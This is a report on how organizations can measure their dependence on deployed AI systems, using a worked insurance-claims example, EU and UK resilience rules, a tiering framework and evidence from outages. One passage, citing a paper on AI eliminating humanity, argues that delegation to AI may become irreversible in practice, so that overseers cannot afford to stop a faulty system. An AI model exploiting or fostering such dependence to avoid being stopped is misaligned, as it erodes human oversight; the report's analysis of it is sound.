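# Indicators of Organizational Dependence on a Deployed AI System

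## What dependence on an AI system means and how it differs from adoption

An organization depends on an AI system when losing the system would push an important service below an acceptable level for longer than the organization can tolerate. Heavy use alone is not dependence. A firm may run every document it writes through an AI model and lose only some time if the model disappears. Light use can also create dependence, as when a firm uses AI at a single step of one process but cannot deliver without it.

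This report distinguishes adoption, dependence, skill erosion and vendor lock-in. Adoption is the use of an AI system in the organization's work, however heavy, regardless of what would happen if the system were removed. Dependence is the state just described. Skill erosion is a decline in what staff can do unaided, including skills that new staff never acquire. Vendor lock-in occurs when switching costs (the money, time and quality lost in moving to another supplier or model) keep an organization with a supplier it would otherwise leave. An organization that has adopted AI can have any one of the other three without the remaining two.

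Adoption is much easier to count than dependence. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that about three quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI. That figure does not measure how many of those firms could keep their services going without it. Supervisors have the same difficulty. In early 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, asked its members how they monitor AI and received 28 responses. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), found that a large majority collected data on adoption, but only a few asked firms how critical their AI applications were.

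### The quantities to measure

Six quantities are enough to state the difference precisely. The right-hand column gives their values for an invented insurance claims office.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Claims office |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Earlier baseline | What the organization produced without the AI before adopting it | 100 claims a day |
| A | Assisted output | What it produces today with the AI | 300 claims a day |
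| W | Unaided output | What it could produce today, at acceptable quality, without the AI | about 55 claims a day |
| M | Minimum acceptable output | The level below which the service counts as failed | 150 claims a day |
| T | Tolerable interruption | The longest time the service may stay below M | 5 working days |
| R | Recovery time | The time needed to get back to M after losing the AI, by any route | depends on the route |

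Before the office deployed the AI, it had 20 handlers who each settled 5 claims a day, so B was 100 claims a day. It now has 12 handlers, who settle 300 claims a day with the AI. Without it, each handler settles 4.6 claims a day, for a total of about 55.

M and T are decisions based on contracts, law, or the organization's own judgment of what its customers can tolerate. Both correspond to long-standing terms in business continuity planning. The glossary in the University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* pages, quoting international standards, defines the "minimum business continuity objective" (M) as the lowest level of service acceptable during a disruption, and the "maximum tolerable period of disruption" (T) as the time before the harm becomes unacceptable. The glossary also lists a "recovery time objective", which differs from R because it is a planner's target, whereas R is the time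 recovery would really take, so an organization can have an objective of two days and an R of two months.

British banks and insurers must set a limit of this kind, called an impact tolerance, for each of their important services. Under *Impact tolerances*, published by their supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the limit must include a length of time, which a firm may combine with a percentage of normal capacity. The claims office's limit combines the two, allowing output to fall below half of normal for up to five working days at a time. The PRA expects firms to assume that disruption will happen and to ignore its cause and probability when they set the limit. This is useful for AI because a manager could otherwise justify a generous T by pointing out that the supplier hardly ever fails.

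Output counts toward M only if its quality is acceptable. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model that keeps scoring every application on time while its decisions get steadily worse, because the firm has moved into a new group of customers. All availability measures stay normal. Under the definitions used here, such a service can fall below M without an outage, so the firm has to decide in advance how many bad decisions count as failure.

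### Three comparisons

**A minus W** is the output the organization would lose on the day the AI went away. For the claims office it is 300 minus 55, or 245 claims a day. The difference is large for any useful tool, so it mainly measures the tool's benefit and is poor evidence of dependence.

**W below B** shows lost capacity. The office could once settle 100 claims a day by hand and can now settle about 55, a fall of about 45. Most of that has nothing to do with skill. Eight handlers left, and at 5 claims each they account for 40. The 12 who stayed are slower by 0.4 of a claim each, which accounts for the other 5 or so. (This values the departed handlers at the rate they actually worked. Valuing them at 4.6 would shift about 3 claims from staffing to speed.)

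An organization depends on an AI system when W is below M and R is longer than T. Without the AI, the office would fall 95 claims short of its minimum every day, for a total of 475 by the end of the fifth day. But if it can get back to 150 claims a day by the fifth day, by whatever means, it is within its limit and does not depend on the AI in the sense used here.

The last two comparisons are separate because an organization can depend on an AI system without any skill erosion or other loss of capacity. Suppose the office had kept all 20 handlers and each still settled 5 claims a day unaided. W would then equal B, at 100, but the office would still be 50 claims a day below M. The AI let the business grow beyond what its original staff could have handled, and that growth raised the minimum.

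An organization can also lose skill without becoming dependent. If the minimum were 50 claims a day, the real office, with its 12 slower handlers, would meet it by hand. It would not be dependent, even though the AI would be just as useful and the loss of skill just as real. Sometimes the service no longer needs the lost skill. A handler who forgets how to find a clause in the old paper index does not affect M, as long as the electronic copy of the policies works without the AI.

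Staffing decisions can change whether a firm depends on an AI system, even when the system and its use stay the same. Shelby gives the example of a firm whose AI assistant takes customers' first queries, with a staffed contact centre as a fallback. As long as the centre can handle the full load, the firm can lose the assistant and carry on. Shelby sees a risk that the firm will be tempted to cut the centre below the size the fallback requires. Neither an adoption survey nor the assistant's own performance figures would show that change.

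### Why the unaided figure is hard to see

Management reports show how an organization performs with the AI (A) but not how it would perform without it (W), because nobody works without the AI on an ordinary day. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes one side of this problem as "capability masking": AI output makes it look as though the organization has replaced a human capability, when it still needs the people. What Rohde calls "capability erosion" may follow, as the firm hires less and has fewer experienced staff. The firm can then keep up its throughput while losing its capacity to recover. The paper synthesizes other people's research, mostly on software development, and does not measure how often this happens, but it is useful as a warning against inferring W from A.

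Managers also take the opposite shortcut and infer W from B, reasoning that the office managed before and could manage again. In the claims office, they would plan on 100 claims a day and get 55. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that removing an AI system rarely restores the conditions that existed before it, because skilled staff have left, unwritten knowledge has been lost, and the remaining staff trust their own judgment less. Frimpong cites research on an accounting firm that lost its software. There is little evidence about what happens after withdrawal, as Frimpong concedes about one of the paper's examples. Amazon abandoned a hiring tool in the late 2010s after failing to correct its bias against women, and there is no independently verified account of how recruiters' judgment fared afterwards.

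How much of the gap comes from skill will vary from place to place. In the best-known field study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors performing colonoscopies without it detected fewer adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. In the terms used here, that is W below B for an individual doctor's work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study covered only nineteen doctors. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The same paper notes, however, that a large body of research on earlier technologies suggests that such loss does occur. An assessor should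 therefore test for skill erosion in each organization rather than infer it from adoption. Even a firm result would not show whether the clinics depended on the AI, because that also requires a minimum acceptable detection rate.

Individual assessments can miss skills that staff never learned, which is another reason to measure the whole organization as well. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "de-skilling" for the atrophy, through long disuse, of a skill the learner once had. An assessor can detect that loss fairly easily by comparing a new result with an old one. A claims handler who joined after the AI was deployed and never learned to settle a claim alone has no old result, so the gap shows up only when the office compares its W with its B.

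### One supplier, or AI as such

"Losing the AI" can mean that a supplier withdraws a model, or that the organization has to stop using AI for the task altogether, perhaps because a regulator orders it or because every available model has the same flaw. If the claims office runs on a single model, W is 55 in both cases. R differs, because the office can return to M by switching to another supplier's model only if it can still use AI for the task.

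If the office loses its supplier but can bring another model into service within five working days, it does not depend on that supplier. Without any AI, it would need 33 handlers to reach 150 claims at 4.6 each, 21 more than it employs. Unless it can borrow enough trained handlers within a week, it depends on AI in general.

An organization that cannot recover in time from losing one supplier, even with every other model available, also cannot recover in time with no AI at all. The reverse does not follow, because an office may be able to change suppliers every month and still be unable to work by hand. Shelby similarly distinguishes services that could move to another model from services that could revert to a manual process or fixed rules, and bases a set of criticality and substitutability tiers on this distinction.

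Vendor lock-in also differs from dependence. A firm may stay with an expensive supplier because switching would cost more than it would save, yet still be able to do the work by hand if the supplier failed. This lock-in weakens the firm's bargaining position without putting any service at risk.

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes Claude, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that access returned in stages, with worldwide release only on July 1. An organization with a T of five working days could not have waited that long and would have needed another model. Probably few organizations were so exposed, because the version on general release had been available for only three days.

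The US Department of Defense was a more established user. In March it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred use of the company's technology after a six-month phase-out. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that the technical switch from one model to another would take minutes, but that retraining people who had learned to rely on Claude would take much longer. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that recertifying systems could take months and that some users were stalling. R has to include every step needed to return the service to M, so the time for the technical switch is the least informative figure here. These reports are good evidence of high switching costs but weaker evidence of dependence, because they do not establish that any military service would have fallen below a defined minimum during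 the change. Some of the resistance was also a matter of preference, as with the contractor who told Air Force Times that Claude was "the best".

### The comparison with electricity

Firms also depend on electricity, and few managers worry about it. Some argue that if this dependence is harmless, there is no reason to treat dependence on AI as a special case.

Dependence on an AI system can be measured in the same way as dependence on any other resource. Shelby points out that resilience rules apply equally whether a service relies on an AI model, a database or a payment network; what matters is what happens to the service if the firm loses that resource. By this test, most offices depend on electricity. Whether dependence is acceptable is a separate question, and the answer depends on how reliable the supply is, what could replace it and how much control the organization has over it.

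Electricity does well on most of these. Power from one station runs the same equipment as power from another, and a hospital can keep a backup generator. AI models are less interchangeable, since two of them can give different answers to the same input. A few firms supply the most capable ones. Shelby also notes that a model reached through an outside interface may change version without notice, and that the customer cannot see inside it. The probability of failure also matters here, although the PRA tells firms to ignore it when they set T. It may be sensible to depend on an AI service that fails for an hour a year and has two ready substitutes.

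Dependence is separate from the quality of the AI. According to Shelby, a system can be accurate, fair, well documented and properly overseen, and still be a severe liability because the firm has no rehearsed way to continue without it. If anything, a good system makes dependence more likely, since it gives the firm less reason to maintain its old arrangements.

A finding of dependence also doesn't mean that the organization must undo it. The claims office would have to pay 21 more handlers to become independent of AI. It might reasonably decide to keep a second supplier on contract and accept the rest of the risk. To make that choice, it needs to know that its output without AI is 55, not the 100 its staff remember.

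### Dependence and the ability to stop a system

Much AI oversight rests on the assumption that someone can switch the system off. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure, and it requires organizations to suspend their use of such a system when they have reason to think it presents a risk. According to Shelby, the main obligations for most high-risk systems start in December 2027, under a deferral that EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026.

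An organization can have the authority to stop a system without being able to bear the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an organization may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find intervention increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. The paper raises the question of whether delegation "remains reversible in practice". It is about risks to civilization and offers no data on individual organizations, but the reasoning also applies to a single office. If the claims manager discovers that the AI has been underpaying a group of claimants, the manager can turn it off that afternoon. Output then drops to 55 claims a day, and if R is longer than five working days, stopping the underpayments causes another failure. The manager will be under pressure to leave the system running while somebody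 looks for a fix.

According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, President Donald Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI immediately, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase out technology already part of military platforms. The Pentagon needed that time even though nobody disputed its power to stop using the product.

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a duty to keep essential services running through an AI interruption at a defined minimum level, such as enough to triage patients or authorize payments. Perez finds no such duty in existing continuity law or in the AI instruments. The British rules on impact tolerances come fairly close for banks and insurers, but they let a firm recover by switching to another AI model. Most other organizations will have to choose their own M and T before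 anyone can determine whether they depend on an AI system.

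## Listing where the AI is used and which services rely on it

Once an organization has chosen M and T for a service, the assessor can look for the AI it relies on. Starting with the service and following the work from the customer's request to the finished result tends to reveal unrecorded AI, because the assessor has to explain how every step gets done. The IT department can usually produce a list of AI tools quickly, but that list includes only the tools somebody already knows about and doesn't show which services need them.

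The number of services is usually manageable. The PRA expects banks and insurers to choose a relatively short list of services that they provide to outside users. An internal service such as payroll would not be on the list in its own right, but a firm still has to trace any internal work that an important service depends on. The claims office has one important service, settling claims.

### Tracing a service to its AI components

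The assessor sits with an insurance claims handler and lists the steps of a claim in order: receiving the documents, reading them, checking the policy, valuing the loss, deciding and paying. For each step, the assessor notes who does it, what software they use, and what they would do if the software returned nothing. The assessor then finds out whether the software contains an AI model. The organization may have built the model, bought it inside another product, or reached it through an outside supplier's interface. Staff may also be using AI through accounts they opened themselves.

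For purchased software, the assessor has to ask the vendor which model the product uses, who developed it, and whether the product works without it. Suppose the claims office finds three components this way. Its main assistant, the only one of the three on the IT department's list, reads each file, checks the policy and proposes a settlement. A scanning product that turns photographed forms into text uses a model from the same developer. Two handlers use free personal accounts to translate foreign letters.

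The scanner changes the assessment most. If the developer withdraws its models, a replacement assistant will have no readable files to work on until the scanner works again, so an R that covered only the assistant would be too short.

No single record would have revealed all three components, so the assessor should compare several.

| Record | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices and expense claims | Paid subscriptions and usage charges | Free accounts, models the organization runs itself, AI that a vendor adds to a product at no extra charge |
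| Network logs | Devices that contact known AI services | Personal phones, and models that a software vendor calls from its own servers |
| API logs (records of one program's requests to another) | Which in-house applications call which model, and when | Staff working in a browser, and most purchased software |
| Supplier lists and contracts | Direct suppliers and sometimes their subcontractors | Accounts staff opened themselves, and models a vendor added after signing |
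| Interviews and observation | What staff use the AI for, and what they would do without it | AI that staff do not recognize as AI, or prefer not to mention |

Disagreements between records are often the best leads. If the network log shows traffic to a translation site but there is no invoice, somebody is probably using a free account. Staff are more likely to explain what they use the account for if the manager has promised not to punish anyone for unapproved use.

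Shelby gives two reasons why such lists are often incomplete. First, AI tends to be introduced below the level at which firms catalogue their services, for example when a delivery team adds a model to a workflow without recording it. Second, the people who review AI for fairness and accuracy rarely share a register with the people responsible for continuity. The assessor should ask whether the firm already has an AI inventory, since it may have a good one that nobody has linked to its services.

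Few organizations seem to keep an up-to-date inventory of the AI systems they use. IBM's *Do you control your AI—or just think you do?* reports that 18% do, based on a survey of 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries that IBM ran with the research firm Oxford Economics between February and April 2026. IBM sells products and advice for managing AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding that customers lack control. The survey also relies on self-reports, which could make the figure too high if executives are reluctant to admit that their records are out of date.

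IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* also reports that 91% of the survey's respondents did not fully understand their organization's AI dependencies. CIO Dive reports that 9% had an "excellent" understanding. The two figures appear to describe the same answers, in which case the 91% includes executives who rated their understanding as good. The survey's finding that 69% attributed their mix of AI vendors to independent decisions by business units is more useful to the assessor, because no central office in such a firm is likely to have a complete list of where AI is used.

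### What financial regulators require firms to map

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, most insurers and many other financial firms to do much of this work. Shelby reads the act as covering AI, because an AI system that supports a financial service is a form of information and communication technology (ICT).

Article 8 of DORA requires firms to identify every business function that ICT supports, the assets behind it, the links between those assets, and every process that depends on an outside ICT provider. Firms must keep inventories of these, update them after each major change, and review how they classify the functions and assets at least once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) adds details that firms must record, including each asset's owner and the functions it supports.

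Under Article 28, firms must also keep a register of all their contracts for ICT services, separating those that support a "critical or important function" from the rest. A function is critical or important if its disruption would materially impair the firm's finances, the continuity of its services, or its compliance with financial services law.

The register's templates, which the European Union (2024) set out in a separate regulation, cover dependence more directly. For each function, a firm reports a recovery time objective in hours and rates the impact of discontinuing the function as low, medium or high. For each outside service that supports a critical function, the firm grades the supplier on a four-point scale from "not substitutable" to "easily substitutable". It also reports whether it has an exit plan and an alternative supplier, and how hard it would be to bring the service in-house.

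An assessor can reuse many of these entries directly, but should first count how many are placeholders. A firm with no recovery time objective enters a zero, and it may enter "assessment not performed" in several other fields, so a register can have every field filled in and still contain very little assessment.

Even a carefully kept DORA register will miss some AI. The duty to list subcontractors applies mainly to services that support critical or important functions. If a firm does not class document scanning as critical or important, the register will probably omit the developer of the model inside the scanner. Models the firm built itself belong in the Article 8 inventories rather than the contract register, and staff's personal AI accounts may be in neither.

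Registers also vary in their level of detail. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, says DORA leaves "function" undefined so that firms can define functions to fit how they are organized. One insurer may list "claims" as a single function, while another may list valuation and fraud checks separately. An AI model used at one step is much easier to overlook in the first insurer's register.

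Firms found the register hard to fill in at first. ESMA (2024), the EU's securities markets supervisor, reported that 6.5% of registers passed every data quality check in a 2024 trial with almost 1,000 firms. Half of the others failed fewer than 5 of the 116 checks, so many of the faults were probably minor. The trial took place before the duty applied and tested the format and consistency of entries, not whether firms had found all their AI.

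In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rule *SYSC 15A.4 Mapping* requires a firm to document the people, processes, technology, facilities and information it needs to deliver each important business service. This map must be good enough to expose vulnerabilities, and the firm must review it at least yearly. If a third party helps deliver the service, the FCA expects the firm to understand that party's resources too.

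The PRA has nearly the same requirement for banks and insurers, and expects them to understand how far they rely on their suppliers' subcontractors. A firm may ask a supplier for its mapping, but the PRA does not require this if the firm can get assurance in another way. A firm's own mapping could therefore omit the model inside a product it bought.

The FCA's *PS26/2* will require British firms to keep a register of their material third-party arrangements and submit it each year. The rules take effect on 18 March 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on operational incident and third-party reporting*.

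The British approach is the better starting point for judging dependence because it ties each resource to a service with a stated tolerance, though DORA's templates capture more about suppliers. Neither DORA's templates nor the British mapping rules require a firm to record W, its output without the AI, but British firms must test whether they can stay within their tolerances.

### Shelby's framework for ranking dependencies

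A complete map may contain dozens of AI components, and the organization cannot test all of them at once. Shelby's framework, published in July 2026, offers a way to rank them. It has five steps:

1. Map every AI component to the important services that rely on it.
2. Classify each component by criticality and substitutability.
3. Extend the service's impact tolerance to cover wrong output as well as outages, and decide in advance how much error counts as failure.
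4. Provide a fallback for every component above the lowest tier, with the staff and practice to make it work.
5. Add up the dependencies on each supplier and manage the total.

Criticality is how much a component contributes to an important service and how severely its failure would strain the service's impact tolerance. Shelby rates it as high or low. Substitutability is how easily the firm could continue the service without the component, and it has three classes. A component is **substitutable** if the firm could adopt another model or supplier within acceptable effort and time. It is **degradable** if the service could fall back, within its impact tolerance, on a reduced or non-AI path such as manual work or fixed rules. It is **irreducible** if the service has no workable fallback and would be lost without it.

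Shelby combines the two ratings into four tiers.

| Tier | Criticality | Class | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, plan for exit, and try to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the component, and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Monitor, and watch for the component spreading into critical services |
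| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

Three invented examples illustrate the framework. The customer service assistant from the previous section goes in Tier 2 because it is very important but the firm still has a contact centre that can handle its workload.

In the second example, a firm replaces its fixed payment-monitoring rules with a machine-learning model. If it has scrapped the old rules and has no other way to monitor payments without AI, the model is irreducible and belongs in Tier 1. The firm can accept that risk openly or pay to maintain rules as a fallback. The tier depends on what the firm did with its old system, so a review of the model alone would not reveal it.

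The third example is a single supplier whose model runs the assistant, several internal tools and the document analysis used to take on new customers. Each use might look tolerable by itself, but losing the supplier would disrupt all of them at once. Shelby treats this case as a concentration of risk and does not assign it a tier. In the UK, the FCA's *SYSC 15A.2 Operational resilience requirements* similarly requires a firm setting a tolerance to consider the combined effect of disruptions to several services that rely on common resources.

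### How far to trust the tiers

The framework is a sensible way to decide what to examine first, but it is much weaker as a measurement. Shelby describes the classification as qualitative and acknowledges that its thresholds are "asserted" and still need calibration. The paper has no data on whether two assessors would put the same component in the same tier, or whether Tier 1 services fare worse in real outages. The examples show how much room there is for judgment. The assistant has high criticality in the first example, but in the third Shelby suggests that none of the supplier's uses, including the assistant, may be critical.

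The published table also assigns no tier to degradable components with low criticality, but Tier 4 is the obvious choice for them.

Tier 2 has a more serious problem because it groups substitutable components with degradable ones. Suppose the claims office could replace both the assistant and the scanner's model within five days. The assistant would be substitutable and go in Tier 2, alongside a service whose staff could do all the work by hand. But if a regulator ordered the claims office and that service to stop using AI, only the service would stay above its minimum.

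The definition of "substitutable" also needs to be stricter. A degradable component must have a fallback that works within the impact tolerance, but a substitutable one need only be replaceable with "acceptable effort and time". A firm could call a supplier substitutable because it has a six-month migration plan, even if the impact tolerance is five days.

The assessor can avoid both problems by recording two recovery times, one for changing supplier and one for working without any AI, and comparing each with T. The component is substitutable if the first is within T, degradable if the second is, and irreducible if neither is. The assessor should then rate criticality as though no fallback existed. Otherwise a good fallback counts twice, lowering the criticality rating and improving the class.

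Shelby also argues that the resilience rules, which firms usually apply to outages, will miss an AI system that keeps running while its answers get worse. This is true of a tolerance that measures only time. But the PRA also says that a service that continues with "insufficient integrity" is outside its tolerance, and that firms should test for this as well as for loss of availability. The rules therefore already cover wrong output, at least in principle, but they lack a method for detecting a gradual decline in a model's answers, which is why Shelby's third step is useful.

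### Why usage figures cannot show dependence

Organizations without a register often rely on usage figures because software suppliers provide them automatically. Common figures include the number of seats (paid user accounts), the number of tokens (fragments of text that suppliers count to measure and bill use), the share of staff who use AI, and the share of output that involved AI. These figures all describe work done with the AI. None of them includes W, M, T or R, so even together they cannot show what would happen without it.

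Suppose a second claims office uses the same assistant, also settles 300 claims a day and has the same minimum of 150, but employs 33 handlers where the first employs 12. In both offices, every handler uses the AI, it is used on every claim, and the number of tokens is about the same. Without the AI, each handler can settle 4.6 claims a day, so the second office can settle about 152 and stay above its minimum, while the first can settle only 55. The only usage figure that differs is the number of seats, and judging by seats would wrongly make the second office look more dependent, because it has almost three times as many.

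National surveys have the same limits. Gallup found early in 2026 that half of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, up from 46% one quarter earlier. The survey covered 23,717 employees, of whom 13% used AI daily, according to WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026).

These are good measures of adoption, but the larger share includes people who use AI three or four times a year, and a daily user may be able to do without it easily. A survey of individuals also can't show whether a service depends on one step that a single employee runs through an AI model each night.

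Surveys that ask about important systems are a better guide to where dependence might exist than counts of firms using AI. In the 2026 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, AI from outside suppliers was present in 53% of high-materiality systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). This figure doesn't show how many of those systems have a working fallback.

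Usage data helps build the register. Logs can reveal components nobody mentioned, and a steep rise in calls from one application may mean that a minor tool has become part of an important service. Low use is harder to interpret, because a model nobody has called for a month may be safe to ignore or may run only at the end of the quarter.

### A sample register entry

The entry below is for the claims office's assistant. It combines fields from the DORA templates with the quantities defined earlier. One column gives the basis for each value, so that readers can tell measurements from assumptions.

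| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Settling claims | Office's list of important services |
| Minimum acceptable output (M) | 150 claims a day | Management decision |
| Tolerable interruption (T) | 5 working days | Management decision |
| Steps that use the component | Reading files, checking policies, proposing settlements | Observation of handlers |
| Component | Claims assistant, from an outside supplier | Contract and API log |
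| Other components with the same developer | Document scanner | Scanner vendor's written answer |
| Assisted output (A) | 300 claims a day | Daily reports |
| Unaided output (W) | About 55 claims a day | Estimate, until the office runs a planned test |
| Recovery time (R) by changing supplier | Unknown | No trial yet; scanner vendor has given no date |
| Recovery time (R) without any AI | More than 5 working days, unless the office can borrow 21 trained handlers | 150 claims at 4.6 per handler, less the 12 employed |
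| Criticality | High | Output falls below M without the component |
| Class and tier | Substitutable (Tier 2) if changing supplier takes 5 working days or less; otherwise irreducible (Tier 1) | The two recovery times |
| Owner | Claims manager | Management decision |
| Next review | Within a year, or sooner if a supplier changes its model or the number of handlers changes | Office policy |

The scanner needs its own entry. The translation accounts probably need only one line, once the assessor has checked how many claims involve a foreign letter.

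The unknown recovery time is the most important item in this entry because it determines whether the assistant belongs in Tier 1 or Tier 2. The office should leave it marked as unknown until somebody has evidence for a number. If the manager enters a guess of two days, the assistant moves to Tier 2 and nobody has a reason to ask the scanner vendor again.

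## Reading past outages for evidence of dependence

An unplanned outage can replace an estimate of W with a measurement, with almost no extra effort. Staff carry on without the AI as well as they can, and the organization's ordinary records show how much they get done. The cause of the outage usually has nothing to do with their work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) describes an outage in September 2020 at a company that supplied AI to customer support agents. An engineer crashed the system by running a load test, a deliberate burst of heavy traffic. The agents' managers had no control over the date, so they could not pick a quiet morning or their strongest team, as they might for a planned trial.

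Organizations that use AI heavily probably have several outages to study. The measurement firm Ookla counted the days on which US users' problem reports for an AI service exceeded ten times that service's median. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the count across four major AI apps rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

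### Comparing the outage with ordinary hours

The assessor first has to find out when the AI was unavailable, and to whom. Suppliers' status pages are convenient but messy records. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a registry of AI outages from status pages and other reports, and had to merge 8,189 reports into 5,868 separate incidents. One supplier, Moonshot, had opened 35 consecutive hourly tickets for a single outage.

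The organization's own logs are better because an outage may not reach everyone. Some of the customer support agents kept their AI suggestions through a crash because they had logged in before it started. Even on a normal day, 30 to 40% of the agents' chats had no suggestions, compared with almost 100% during the September 2020 crash.

The next step is to choose comparison hours. Wu uses the same hours of the day on the five days before the outage, and separately the same hours on the same weekday one, two and three weeks earlier. Wu drops any comparison period that had an outage of its own, and requires at least two clean ones. With several outages to combine, the calculation is:

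output ratio = total output during the outages ÷ total output expected for those hours

The expected output for each outage is the average output in its comparison periods. Adding up the figures for all outages before dividing gives less weight to an outage at a quiet time, when the office would have settled only two or three claims, than to one on a busy morning.

Suppose the claims office loses its assistant from 10:00 to 13:00 on a Tuesday. The office normally settles 300 claims in a 7.5-hour day, which is 40 an hour, or 120 in three hours. During the outage it settles 34, a ratio of 0.28. The assistant had already read the files for 12 of those claims before it failed. Handlers settled the other 22 entirely by hand, a rate of 7.3 an hour, or 55 a day.

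That matches the estimate in the register, but a count of 22 is small. If handlers would settle 22 on average in such a period, chance could easily produce a count from about 13 to 31, or 33 to 78 claims a day. Several outages would narrow the range, but one may be enough for this office, because even 78 claims a day is far below the minimum of 150.

How staff behave in an outage can also distort the figure. Handlers who expect the assistant back by lunch may put off difficult claims or wait, so the count could understate how many claims they would process if they had no choice. If they pick out the easy claims, the count could overstate that number. The assessor should ask handlers what they did and compare the mix of claims they processed with a normal morning's.

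W includes only work of acceptable quality, so measuring output alone is not enough. If a supervisor rechecks the 22 claims and finds serious errors in two, only 20 count, and the estimate of W falls to 50. The assessor should also record the backlog (86 claims) and follow it until it clears. If the office settles 343 claims on each of the next two days, it clears the backlog and shows that it can settle 43 more claims than usual in a day with the AI working.

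Finally, the assessor has to check whether anything else failed at the same time. Many AI services run on the same cloud platforms as other business software. Among the AI disruptions in Wu's registry with a stated cause, 27% came from a problem at a cloud provider or similar upstream service. If the same problem took down the office's claims database, the AI outage caused only part of the loss. Another 19% came from overload, which may be more likely when customers are also busy. Suppliers gave no root cause in 95% of the status reports, so the assessor often has to work this out.

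An analyst can test the method by repeating the calculation for the same hours on the day before the outage, when the AI was working. The ratio should be close to 1. If it is well below 1, something other than the outage was already reducing output.

### Four patterns and their likely meanings

| Pattern | Likely meaning | Other explanations to check |
|---|---|---|
| Output dips, then runs above normal until the backlog clears | The outage delayed the work, and the organization has spare capacity when the AI is running | A burst of new work happened to follow the outage |
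| Output dips and the missing work never gets done | Customers went elsewhere, or the work could not wait | Another failure, or a decline that began before the outage |
| No change | The service can run without the AI for at least that long | Staff switched to another model, the outage missed them, or they were using work the AI had already prepared |
| Output stays above the earlier baseline (B) without the AI | Staff have kept or improved their skills | More staff, more experienced staff, or easier work |

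None of these patterns establishes dependence until the assessor compares it with M and T.

### Support agents who stayed faster without the AI

The customer support study is the best-known example of staff performing above their earlier baseline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. The AI suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average with the AI.

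The researchers then looked at outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, and compared the length of agents' chats during them with the length of the same agents' chats before they had the AI. If the agents had only been relying on the suggestions, their chats should have returned to the old length or become longer. Instead, they were roughly 15 to 25% shorter than before. When the AI was working, chats were 10 to 15% shorter.

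It would be odd if agents really worked faster without the AI than with it. The researchers warn that the outage estimates are noisy and that outages were rare and "not necessarily random", so agents may have been handling different kinds of chats. The gain's growth over time is more persuasive. Agents who lost the AI one month after getting it were not much faster than before they had it, but those who lost it after three months were. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start kept a large gain during outages, while those who had often ignored them showed none. This pattern would be expected if agents learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers responded.

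W per person was therefore probably above B for these agents, unlike in the claims office. But length was the only outcome available for individual chats, so the outage analysis could not check whether shorter chats were an improvement or left customers' problems unsolved.

An assessor repeating this comparison should also account for what agents learn from experience. Agents in the study who never had the AI went from resolving about 1.8 problems per hour to about 2.5 over their first eight to ten months. A firm that compared an agent's performance in the first month with their performance during an outage a year later could easily credit the AI with skill the agent would have gained anyway.

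The result may not apply to systems that do more of the work, because these agents read each suggestion and decided what to send. A claims handler who only approves a finished settlement has less chance to learn how to reach one.

### Dependence in building and dependence in running

An organization can use AI to build a service that then runs without it. An AI outage may therefore stop development without interrupting the service. Wu's study distinguishes between using AI to build a service and using it to run one.

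The registry includes 709 disruptions, each lasting between one hour and a day, that affected software developers using models from 17 AI suppliers. Wu combined it with records from Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger of transactions) on which traders compete using automated programs. Arbitrage programs profit from price differences between exchanges. Sandwich programs trade just before and after someone else's order to profit from the price movement it causes. Liquidation programs repay part of a borrower's loan when the collateral loses too much value, and receive some of that collateral at a discount.

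The ledger records both the release of new trading programs and the trades existing ones make, so Wu could see whether an AI outage affected building programs, running them, or both. The release figures below are for an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, and the trading figures compare outage periods with the same hours on nearby days. A value of 1 means no change, and the 95% interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data.

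| Measure | Ratio to normal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses releasing a new trading program, same day | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |
| Arbitrage transactions during outages | 0.95 | 0.88 to 1.04 |
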